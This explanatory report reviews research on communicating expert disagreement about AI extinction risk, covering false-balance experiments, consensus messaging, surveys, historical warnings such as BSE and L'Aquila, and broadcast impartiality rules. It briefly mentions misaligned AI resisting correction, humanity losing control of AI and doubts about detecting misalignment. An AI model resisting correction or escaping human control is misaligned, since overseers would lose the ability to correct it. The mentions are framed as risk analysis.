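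A count of articles can't show how readers interpreted them, and newspapers' coverage changes over time. Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?* described a later study by Max Boykoff, which found that by 2005 and 2006 the same papers no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus.

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler showed every participant a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. The comments added no information about how far the panel agreed, but people who read them were worse at distinguishing issues on which the panel largely agreed from issues on which it was split. They were about a third less likely to see a consensus, according to Pacific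 Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*.

In a University of Waterloo article, Koehler explained that he had climate change in mind but ran the experiments on economic issues and on films, with critics as the film experts. That makes the result more useful for other subjects. Few people have a political stake in what critics think of a film, so partisanship probably doesn't explain the result.

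Some newsrooms use weight-of-evidence reporting, in which a story presents the dispute and states where the evidence and most experts stand. Megan Imundo and David Rapp tested such statements on climate change. Northwestern University (2022) reported that giving both sides led people to doubt the scientific consensus, no matter who voiced the contrarian view. When participants also read a statement emphasising how broadly experts agree, they gave less weight to the people denying climate change.

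Imundo and Rapp's result is compatible with Koehler's because the two experiments made different comparisons. Imundo and Rapp compared balanced coverage with and without a statement of consensus, and the statement helped. Koehler compared a full count with and without opposing comments, and participants who saw the comments misjudged the agreement despite having the exact numbers. Together, the results suggest that a sentence about where most experts stand is worth including but won't fully cancel the impression left by two opposing quotes. A reporter who wants readers to remember the split may have to change the quotes too, for example by asking a dissenter to say how unusual their view is.

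### What a consensus message changes

The leading explanation of how such statements work is the gateway belief model, which Sander van der Linden and three colleagues proposed in 2015. It describes a chain:

1. A reader learns that about 97% of climate scientists accept that people are causing climate change.
2. The reader raises their own estimate of how many scientists agree.
3. This leads to smaller changes in whether the reader thinks climate change is happening, whether they think people are causing it, and how much they worry about it.
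4. Those changes together make the reader more likely to support public action.

Researchers have tested the first half of the chain many times. Across 43 randomised experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines, a single consensus message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations on average, and their belief in the scientific fact itself by 0.12. This means the average person who saw a message would estimate more agreement than about 71% of those who had not, but would hold the scientific belief more strongly than only about 55% of them. If the messages had no effect, both figures would be 50%. The effect on estimates of agreement varied so much between experiments that a new one could plausibly find anything from a slight decrease to a very large increase.

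*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants. The model fitted the data well, and consensus messages had significant effects on belief, worry and support for public action.

Dan Kahan, who studied science communication at Yale, criticized the original evidence in 2017. He argued that in the 2015 experiment, people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The apparent chain came from a statistical model in which people who revised their estimate of agreement also tended to change their other answers. Van der Linden and colleagues disputed this, and the later experiments do show a small effect on belief. But Kahan identified a weakness in any study of this kind. Researchers can randomly assign who sees a message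 but not who then believes that scientists agree, so the later links in the chain rest partly on correlation.

Other critics point out that some people react against being told what experts think, or see the experts as political opponents. Evidence on how much this matters is mixed.

Nearly all the messages in these experiments reported overwhelming agreement. The researchers who pooled the 43 experiments had to decide whether a percentage counted as a consensus, and their lowest figure was 82%. One experiment outside that group tested a smaller majority. About 1,600 Americans guessed how many scientists, or how many supporters of a political party, favoured expanding nuclear power, and then saw the actual figure, which was 65% for scientists. People who saw the scientists' figure tended to raise their estimates, but their attitudes to nuclear power did not improve in the way the gateway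 model predicts. Because every participant saw a figure, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the 65%, but it does give a reason not to assume that a two-thirds majority persuades people as a near-unanimous one does.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), by researchers at the University of Maryland, Texas Tech and Stony Brook, applies the model to AI, though not to its dangers. It reports two preregistered experiments, with plans published before data collection. Consensus messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness, but only indirectly. They raised perceived consensus, which was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these were associated with more support. Beliefs mattered more for people who doubted that scientists can work together effectively, and hope mattered more for people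 who trusted them to.

Kahan's criticism also applies here, because such an analysis can show an indirect effect even if the people who saw the message end up no more supportive than the people who didn't. The experiments also concern AI that benefits society. A reader can think scientists agree that AI is useful in medicine without knowing what scientists think about losing control of it. A story that treats agreement on the first as agreement on the second misleads readers, because there is no consensus on the second.

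### Ranges and open disagreement

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that admitting uncertainty about a number only slightly reduced readers' trust in the number and its source. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the live BBC News website. Participants read a fact on a subject such as global warming or immigration, with either a single number, a number and a range, or a verbal statement that the number was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, and the small drop in trust came mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is another reason to print a range, besides the trouble readers have with phrases like "very unlikely".

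The range in those experiments described the precision of a measurement. Readers seem to respond worse to disagreement among experts. In a 2020 review of experiments on uncertainty in science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice separated technical uncertainty, such as error ranges and probabilities, from what they call consensus uncertainty, in which experts or studies conflict. They found that technical uncertainty had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while consensus uncertainty tended to have negative effects.

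Forecasts of AI catastrophe blur the distinction between measurement error and disagreement among experts. The range in the AI experts' extinction forecast from the 2022 tournament reflects how much they disagreed. Printed as "3% (0.25–12%)", the forecast looks like a measurement with a margin of error, so readers might accept it as calmly as they accept a range around an unemployment figure. A writer who presents it this way may keep readers' trust by misleading them about the kind of uncertainty involved.

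There is some evidence about what readers infer from disagreement. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,545 Americans about climate change. They asked people to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing it, and to answer the same questions at each level. Among the 847 people who got no other information, belief in human-caused climate change rose by an average of 0.24 points on a 100-point scale for each extra percentage point of agreement. At that rate, going from an even split to 99% agreement would raise belief by about 12 points.

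As agreement rose, people also rated scientists on both sides as more skilled but more biased, meaning more likely to take a position whatever the evidence. Orchinik and colleagues point out that both inferences make sense, since a field can agree either because its members have found the truth or because they share a prejudice. An open split could therefore make AI researchers look less competent but also less biased. However, in another sample of 1,446 people, agreement affected the perceived skill of the majority but had little effect on the other ratings, including those for bias.

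About a quarter of participants became less convinced on average as agreement increased. More than half (54%) lowered their belief when the figure went from 97% to 99%. Some of them may have found near-unanimity suspicious, but people who rate their belief on a 100-point scale several times will also give slightly different answers by chance. Everybody saw all five levels and could probably guess what the researchers were interested in, which is another reason not to expect the same numbers from somebody reading a single news story.

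Orchinik and colleagues found that a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science made the message modestly more convincing, raising belief among participants who read it by about 2.4 points beyond the effect of the consensus figure. This supports explaining how experts reached a view as well as how many hold it. With AI risk, an honest explanation of this kind might lower trust, because writers would have to mention that much of the case is theoretical and that no method for estimating the probability has a track record.

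### What carries over from climate research

Researchers know that a large majority of experts agree on climate change. They do not know what share agree on AI risk, because most people invited to the large surveys did not answer. Expert opinion on AI risk also appears more divided, and the split depends on the claim.

The effect of opposing quotes probably carries over to AI risk, since Koehler found it with economists and film critics. But whether the quotes misrepresent the field depends on what the two people disagree about. Suppose a story quotes one researcher who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 10% and one who thinks it is lower. AI researchers divide fairly evenly at that threshold, so one quote from each side represents them reasonably well. If the first researcher instead thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, the same format makes a small minority look like half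 the field.

Reporters can use consensus messages only for claims that experts agree on. They can tell readers that experts overwhelmingly think today's chatbots can't take control of humanity, but there is no consensus to report on the size of the future risk. Writing that "many experts are worried" doesn't tell readers how common the worry is, because "many" could mean 10% or 90%.

Climate researchers' measure of success does not carry over to AI risk. In their experiments, a message works if it moves readers towards what nearly all climate scientists believe. If somebody reads about AI and raises their estimate of extinction from 5% to 15%, nobody can say whether they are now better informed. Inoculation, in which people read a warning about misleading tactics before they see a false claim, has the same problem. On climate change, it has preserved part of the effect of consensus messages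 when readers also saw misinformation. Using it on AI risk would mean deciding in advance that one side is trying to deceive the public, although both sides include serious researchers.

### Headlines about extinction

Critics of the severe warnings often argue that these distract people from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in the United Kingdom and the rest were American. Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risk, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style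 of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

The table compares people who saw headlines about existential risk with the control group. The last column is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests the researchers ran. By convention, a figure below 0.05 counts as significant.

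| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
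| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Headlines about extinction made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause it. Only one result went clearly in the direction the critics predict, a fall of 0.42 in how serious people thought immediate harm would be. That fall just missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In that experiment, people rated immediate harm as more likely than existential catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen.

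This is good evidence that alarming headlines don't make readers dismiss present harm, but much weaker evidence about distraction in general. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could give both a high score. Hoes and Gilardi did not test people who have to choose between them, such as an editor with one front page or a legislature with time for one AI bill. They also measured opinions immediately after people read the headlines, not weeks later.

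UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment suggesting that dates matter less to readers than to forecasters. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of their 2,440 American participants that AI would transform work by 2026, others by 2030 and others by 2060. The shorter timelines had little effect on how worried people were about jobs, and did not change their support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. The experiment was about employment, and a date for extinction might have a stronger effect.

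### A lecture and a list of slogans

Longer arguments may change more minds than headlines do. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of the 89 attendees, out of about 180, who answered the same survey before and after.

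The main question was the AI Impacts survey's general question about extinction or disempowerment. Kestin and Soares added an instruction to assume that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, so the answers are conditional on that assumption. The mean answer rose by about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same band both times. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the shift look larger than it was. The people who knew least about the subject changed their answers the most.

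| Prior familiarity, by people's own account | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Mean change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

These people had chosen to attend an event about a book whose title predicts everyone's death, and their median estimate was 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in 2023. The event had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answers after an hour spent on something else, or changed them out of politeness to Soares, who is also a co-author of the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and possible social pressure. They also report that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people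 tended to raise their estimates than if increases and decreases were equally common. This is evidence that the audience's estimates rose, but it doesn't show whether they became more accurate.

The share of the audience who felt "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and the increase was largest among people with little prior familiarity. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of greater clarity. But people who have studied the question for years still disagree about it, so newcomers who feel surer after an hour may have learned one side's case well without learning how much disagreement there is. The experts in Field's survey, by contrast, hardly changed their minds after reading a short warning. The lecture was longer than the warning and its audience was very different, so we can't tell from these results whether format or expertise explains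 the difference.

Advocacy organisations have tested which messages appeal to people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined how to mobilise the public on AI. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about the technology. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups.

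This method can only rank messages against one another. Somebody who always prefers a message about jobs may still believe that AI could kill everyone, and the researchers did not ask whether the messages changed any beliefs. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular one about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to build demand for policies that would also reduce the most severe risks. That may be sound advice for a campaign, but a journalist has a different task. A story about unemployment does not help readers judge whether a misaligned system would resist correction. If a campaign group mainly worried about extinction offers a reporter a story about children and chatbots, readers should learn both that the harm is real and why the group is promoting it.

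### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have tested how readers respond to the real spread of AI experts' estimates. The closest is an informal poll of around 570 Americans, which AI Impacts describes in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Respondents estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short passages, and then estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it.

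A passage reporting what experts believe did worst at raising people's estimates, worse even than a dummy passage arguing that AI might contribute a lot to music production. A likely reason is that the experts were less worried than the public. The version in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives typical expert medians of 0.4% to 5%, though participants may have seen slightly different wording. Participants' own first estimates had a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. One reader of the results suggested that people moved towards the experts' number. If so, a fact that campaigners often cite to alarm the public can reassure it instead. With roughly 45 people per passage, however, the ranking could easily differ in another poll.

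The same project gives weak evidence that including objections lowers readers' estimates. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each passage, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Later rounds left out the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. However, the first round was tiny, and AI Impacts was comparing different rounds rather than randomly assigned groups. A reader's conclusion could still plausibly depend heavily on whether they last read an argument, an objection or a reply to the objection.

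Neither comparison shows what happens when people see the full range of AI researchers' answers. They might form an accurate picture of a divided field, decide that the experts know nothing, or remember only the estimate closest to their own.

Researchers could fairly easily test how these formats affect readers' picture of expert opinion. They could randomly give people the median survey answer alone, the median with a chart of all the answers, two opposing quotes, or the quotes with the chart. They could then ask, "Out of 100 AI researchers, how many would put the risk at 10% or more?" and compare the replies with the survey, without first deciding which experts are right.

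## What happened when past minority warnings were dismissed or amplified?

When a new brain disease began killing British cattle in the 1980s, officials wrongly assured people that beef was safe. A decade later, newspapers printed forecasts of the human death toll that were also wrong, some by a factor of thousands. A warning can identify a real danger and still badly misjudge its size. Officials and the press can dismiss or amplify a warning whether or not it is accurate, and across four well-known disputes they did both.

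| Dispute | The warning | Right in direction? | Right in size? | Dismissed or amplified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mad cow disease, Britain | People could catch it from beef, and half a million might die | Yes | No, 178 people died | Officials dismissed it, and newspapers later amplified it |
| Kuwait oil fires, 1991 | Smoke could ruin harvests in South Asia and perhaps far beyond | Only near the fires | No | Television and newspapers amplified it |
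| L'Aquila earthquake, 2009 | Radon gas showed that a big earthquake was coming | Yes, but on inadequate evidence | Yes, loosely | The press spread it, and officials dismissed it |
| Airborne COVID-19, 2020 | The virus also travels through the air in tiny particles | Yes | It gave no figure to check | Officials dismissed it |

"Minority" has a looser meaning here than in surveys of AI researchers. Accounts of these disputes mention no polls of experts, so the word means only that those giving the warning disagreed with official advice or with most of the specialists reporters quoted.

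### Mad cow disease

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in November 1986. In 1989 a government working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. The public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, found that the government then lost sight of this warning. According to the inquiry, ministers believed the risk was remote and did not lie to the public. But their campaign of reassurance, which was meant to prevent an alarmist overreaction, was a mistake, and the public felt betrayed when the truth came out.

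Phillips is fairly kind to the officials. In *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, Van Zwanenberg and Millstone reject many policymakers' claim to have been "ultra precautionary" and argue that policy did not properly reflect the available evidence.

The best-known dissenter on BSE was Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds University, who called in 1990 for the slaughter of six million cattle. According to Beckett's *Mad about bad food An independent mind* (1996), a Conservative MP called him a "bogus professor" and agriculture ministry spokesmen called him a crank. In March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably infected people, after doctors found ten patients with a new fatal brain disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD).

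Lacey was right about the danger, but his estimates of the death toll were much less accurate. That August he told Beckett that the most likely total was "half a million" deaths over 20 years. Peter Behan, a neurologist who broadly sympathised with him, replied that Lacey had overestimated the total and might be "wrong in the specifics but right in principle". The London *Observer* went much further in a scenario that *The Grocer* later recalled, in which half a million Britons were dying every year by 2016 and the Channel Tunnel was blocked with French concrete.

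The National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) counts 178 British deaths from vCJD and no surviving patients. Lacey's figure was therefore about 2,800 times too high. The total could still rise a little, because some people may have genes that lengthen the incubation period. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) gives a 48% chance of no further cases and an average of 2.7 more.

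Lacey's critics could not have known the right figure either. Around 2000 the epidemiologist Roy Anderson estimated that between 63 and 136,000 people would die. The range was wide because nobody knew how infectious the meat was or how long the disease took to appear. "I think in a normal world we wouldn't have published," Anderson told Prospect. The range included the actual death toll, though it was so wide that it looks almost useless. A headline that gave only the upper end would have been too high by a factor of more than 700.

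A fair report in 1990 could have said that nobody had found a human case and that government advisers thought the risk remote, but that similar diseases take years to cause symptoms, so the lack of cases was not yet very reassuring. By August 1996, it could have said that people were dying of a disease probably caused by BSE, that the estimate of half a million deaths was Lacey's own, and that even a sympathetic colleague thought it too high.

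### The Kuwait oil fires

On 22 January 1991, as the first Kuwaiti oil wells burned during the Gulf War, the astronomer Carl Sagan appeared on the American news programme *Nightline*. He said he expected the fires to have effects "very similar" to those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which caused a "year without a summer" and crop failures on two continents. Sagan said this "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia and perhaps for much of the Northern Hemisphere. He also made the case in the *Los Angeles Times*.

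This was a serious argument. As Zimmer (1992) explained in *Discover* magazine, it went roughly as follows:

1. Black smoke absorbs sunlight, heats up and rises.
2. If it rises above most of the rain, it can stay up long enough to spread over Asia.
3. Its shade cools the Tibetan plateau, perhaps by only a couple of degrees.
4. The summer monsoon depends on hot air rising over the plateau and drawing in moist air from the ocean. A cooler plateau could therefore weaken the rains on which hundreds of millions of people rely for food.

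The argument failed at its early steps. The soot was about half as dark as everyone had expected, so it rose less. Smoke particles also unexpectedly mixed with water, so rain probably washed them out faster. Most of the smoke rose only about two miles. The monsoon still came, although Kuwait was sometimes 20 degrees colder than normal and Bahrain had its coldest May on record.

The milder forecasts were more accurate. British and German teams had predicted local cooling and an unaffected monsoon, which is close to what happened. But nobody had foreseen the chemistry of the smoke, and Zimmer concluded that "in one way or another, everyone was wrong". King Hussein of Jordan had warned that carbon dioxide from the fires would speed up global warming, so he and Sagan were wrong in opposite directions, as the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) pointed out. The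 fires still did serious damage, and public health experts estimated that the polluted air would kill about 1,000 Kuwaitis within a year.

Sagan had spoken for about two minutes. Richard Turco, who worked on the forecast with him, complained that on television "all the contingencies get dropped out, and you get saddled with one prediction". A reporter could have explained in one sentence that Sagan's group feared the fires could disrupt the monsoon if they burned long enough and the smoke rose high enough. A second sentence could have added that other atmospheric scientists expected rain to remove most of the soot, since at least one was telling the press so that same week.

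### The L'Aquila earthquake

Small earthquakes began shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila in January 2009, and many residents slept outdoors. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, made headlines by predicting a large earthquake. He relied entirely on measurements of radon, a gas that escapes from rock, Lucibella reports. Many researchers considered this evidence inadequate, according to Discover's *Scientist Smackdown*. The authorities cited Giuliani for causing alarm and banned him from making public statements.

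On 31 March seven members of an official risk commission met to assess the danger. The scientists among them raised the possibility of a major earthquake, according to Science Chronicle (2016). But Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, said the tremors posed "no danger", a statement The Local calls key to the later prosecution. A wiretap suggested that his superior, Guido Bertolaso, had called the meeting as a "media move" to calm people. It also implicated Bertolaso in planting the idea that small tremors made the city safer by releasing energy, Rosen (2014) reports. Bertolaso, too, faced manslaughter charges, but a court cleared him.

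An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck on 6 April and killed more than 300 people. According to *Could we have predicted L'Aquila?* (Dacey, 2010), Giuliani had phoned friends the day before, afraid that a large earthquake was hours away. This doesn't show that the radon method works, because anyone who keeps predicting a big earthquake during a series of tremors will be right if one comes. The method needs testing against all the times when radon rose and no earthquake followed.

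In October 2012 a court convicted all seven commission members of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. An appeal court cleared the six scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reported. The prosecution had accused the seven of "disastrous reassurance", not of failing to predict the earthquake. At the appeal, defence lawyers argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link.

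Giulio Selvaggi, one of the six, called short-term earthquake prediction an "impossibility", but he also told reporters that official maps put L'Aquila in the highest hazard category, according to Motherboard. A fair report before the earthquake would have included both points. Nobody could say whether a big earthquake would strike that week, and the tremors did not show that one was coming, but the city was in one of the most dangerous parts of the country, so residents had good reason to take precautions.

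### Airborne COVID-19

In February 2020 two specialists in airborne particles, Lidia Morawska and Junji Cao, worried that health authorities would overlook airborne spread of the new coronavirus. They wrote a commentary about it, according to their group's own account, as summarised by CIDRAP. On 28 March the World Health Organization (WHO) posted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" on Twitter. The accompanying graphic, *FACT CHECK* (2020), said that droplets from coughs and speech are "too heavy to hang in the air".

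The WHO's technical advice was more careful and included qualifications that were missing from the slogan. *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), dated the day after the post, opened its conclusion with "according to current evidence" and described droplets as the primary route. Michigan Public (2020) reported on the day of the post that the WHO also accepted that the virus might become airborne during some hospital procedures, such as putting a patient on a ventilator.

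On 1 April Morawska's group e-mailed the leaders of the WHO's COVID-19 response, and a video meeting followed two days later. In July more than 200 scientists published an appeal to "recognize the potential for airborne spread". According to Science Chronicle (2020), the WHO acknowledged on 9 July that the virus could spread through the air in closed settings. Advisory Board (2022) dates the acknowledgement to 20 October, and even then the WHO limited it to places such as crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. The dates differ because the WHO changed its position in stages. It later accepted that the particles can travel beyond the distance of a conversation.

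Experts disagree about how much harm the delay did. Dale Fisher, who chaired the steering committee of a WHO outbreak network, doubted that confusion over airborne spread had a defining effect on the pandemic, according to Medical Brief.

This is the only case in which a nearly fair report appeared at the time. The Washington Examiner's *World Health Organization insists coronavirus not an airborne disease* reported both the WHO's denial and an American laboratory study that had found airborne transmission "plausible". It needed only a sentence explaining that "plausible" did not mean anyone had shown airborne transmission outside the laboratory.

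### Why remembered warnings give no base rate

Counting the successes in the table can't support any conclusion about AI. Anyone who starts from a disaster and searches backwards will nearly always find someone who warned of it, but will rarely find the people who gave similar warnings before nothing happened. Resources quotes a truism of risk management, that "every disaster was predicted by someone, sometime, somehow". After the L'Aquila earthquake, people even pointed to toads 70 km away that had behaved oddly beforehand.

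Selective memory can make minority warnings seem much more reliable than they are. Suppose experts give 1,000 minority warnings and 50 of them (5%) turn out to be right. People remember 80% of the correct warnings, because a disaster followed, but only 4% of the 950 false ones. They then remember 40 correct warnings and 38 false ones, so they think minority warnings are right about half the time.

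Selection can also favor false alarms. A writer who collects famous ones will find Sagan and miss Morawska, which further weakens the argument that doomsayers are always wrong. "They laughed at the aerosol scientists too" and "Remember the oil fires" are equally poor arguments about AI. To get a real base rate, someone would have to list all the minority warnings in a field before knowing how they turned out, and decide which fields resemble AI.

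### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the warning may look false afterwards. Blood transfusions gave vCJD to three people in Britain, and researchers feared many more cases. Since 1999 the blood services have removed white cells from donated blood, and Roberts and colleagues know of no later transfusion that led to the disease. Someone who looked only at the number of cases might conclude that the fear had been exaggerated. Clarke (2007) modelled such epidemics, judged large ones possible but unlikely, and found that the public health measures had worked.

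Anyone whose prediction failed can use the same defence, so it needs checking against dates. It does little to explain why Lacey's forecast of half a million was wrong. People in Britain had already eaten about 750,000 infected cattle between 1980 and 1996, according to *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2002), and precautions taken after his August 1996 forecast could not undo that exposure. Earlier precautions, such as the 1988 ban on feeding cattle remains to cattle, limited the damage, but he already knew about them when he made the forecast. It more likely failed because BSE doesn't pass easily from cattle to people.

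Sagan can't claim much credit for prevention either. Firefighters put out the last burning well on 6 November 1991, far sooner than the three years some had feared, but the summer monsoon had already ended.

If AI companies or governments take strong precautions and no catastrophe follows, both sides will claim they were right. A reporter can prepare for that now by asking people who give warnings which precautions would lower their estimate of the risk, and by how much. Their answers would at least be on record before anyone knew the outcome.

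When an official tells people there is no danger, they may take fewer precautions, which helps make the reassurance false.

### "No evidence of danger" and "evidence of no danger"

Officials in three of these cases made much the same mistake. They knew of no good evidence for a danger but spoke as if they had good evidence against it. A lack of evidence counts against a danger only to the extent that people have looked for it in ways that would have revealed it.

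Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that some danger is real. Researchers then look for it and find nothing. If their method never gives false alarms, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Chance that the search would find a real danger | Reader's credence after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

"We found no evidence of danger" is reassuring in the top row but means little in the bottom row. Britain in 1990 was near the bottom row. vCJD takes about 12 years on average to appear, and few people had been eating infected beef for that long, so there would have been almost no deaths to find even if BSE was going to kill people.

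A writer who reports an absence of evidence should also describe the search that produced it. "No AI system has taken control from humanity" is true and informative about existing systems, but it tells readers little about much more capable ones, which nobody has been able to test. METR raised the same issue when it doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment. When a weak search finds nothing, the reader's view of the risk should barely change. The missing evidence isn't a sign of danger either, and treating it as one was a mistake that contributed to the 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons.

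Single words also caused misunderstandings. According to FWi's *Safe beef `did not mean zero risk* (1998), Kenneth Calman, formerly the government's chief medical officer, told the BSE inquiry that by "safe" he had meant that the risk was negligible, not zero. He pointed out that people call a driver safe without meaning that the driver will never have an accident. The definition is reasonable, but he gave it years after people had decided what to eat. *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014) quotes the writer David Wolman, who investigated the L'Aquila trial and thought "improbable" had caused a similar misunderstanding. He said scientists who hear the word remember that rare events do occur, while other people hear "it ain't gonna happen". When an AI company calls a model safe, a reporter can ask how much risk the company still counts as safe, and print the answer.

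Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, calls the WHO's post a particularly bad example of a nearly universal mistake. Sandman (2022) writes that the pressure to sound certain is strongest when uncertainty is greatest. Overconfidence makes some people suspicious at once and leaves others feeling betrayed later, and it makes the speaker slower to accept new evidence. The WHO had room in the same post to write, "We think it spreads mainly through droplets, and we are still studying whether it also spreads through the air."

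## What rules do newsrooms, encyclopedias and assessment bodies follow?

Journalists have no shared rules for covering warnings about AI. The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026) reported in May that journalism organisations had not issued consistent guidelines on using generative AI or on covering it, so technology reporters had set their own standards. Most writers therefore borrow rules that other people made for other disputes. Those rules give quite different results for the same sentence, such as this version of Hubinger's estimate:

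> There is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade.

### Due impartiality in British broadcasting

Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, requires "due impartiality" in news, including the BBC's. *Section Five* of its broadcasting code defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme. Broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time or cover every argument. On major controversies, they must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give each due weight, in one programme or in clearly linked programmes at around the same time.

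AI risk fits Ofcom's definition of an industrial controversy, which covers industrial issues that politicians, companies or the media are debating. A programme could therefore interview Hinton alone about the 10% figure, provided a linked programme soon covered the other significant views. But Ofcom doesn't define "significant" in the rule, or explain how an editor should decide how much weight each view is due.

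The latest edition of the BBC's guidelines took effect in September 2025 and puts the section on impartiality before the one on accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. The Christian Institute's *BBC journalists reminded to uphold impartiality by including ‘offensive views’* (2025) quotes the aim that "no significant strand of thought is under-represented or omitted". BBC staff must also challenge contentious views and give the speaker a fair chance to respond.

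Rules like these can still produce false balance. In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage for the BBC Trust, then its governing body. According to Chemistry World's *The BBC Trust's review of the corporation's science reporting*, Jones thought the quality was generally high, but that an "over-rigid" use of the impartiality guidelines gave "undue attention to marginal opinion", for example on the MMR vaccine. He recommended giving views due weight, which meant telling audiences where most scientific opinion lies and leaving room for real disagreements among scientists.

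Researchers at Imperial College London analysed the BBC's output for the same review and found a different weakness: only one in eight broadcast science news items included a comment from a scientist unconnected with the research. AI coverage can easily have both problems if a programme repeats a company's safety claims without checking them and later stages a debate between someone who predicts catastrophe and an AI enthusiast.

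The BBC followed Jones's advice unevenly. According to Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of ‘due weight’ in the BBC’s coverage* (2012), *Newsnight*'s science editor suggested a discussion between two scientific perspectives for an item on primate research, instead of the usual "pro" and "anti" guests. But in September 2012 the programme followed a report on Arctic sea ice with a debate between two politicians. It had apparently booked them to discuss policy, but they argued about the science.

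In February 2014, Radio 4's *Today* programme similarly put the climate scientist Brian Hoskins on air with Nigel Lawson, a politician who rejected much of climate science. Ponsford (2014) reported in *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’* that Jones accused BBC News of ignoring his review. Ceri Thomas, the BBC's head of news programmes, replied that Lawson was supposed to talk about policy and that live debates sometimes go wrong. He also defended such debates in principle, because he thought science was too important to leave to scientists, who should sometimes face opponents from outside science, provided the programme describes those opponents accurately.

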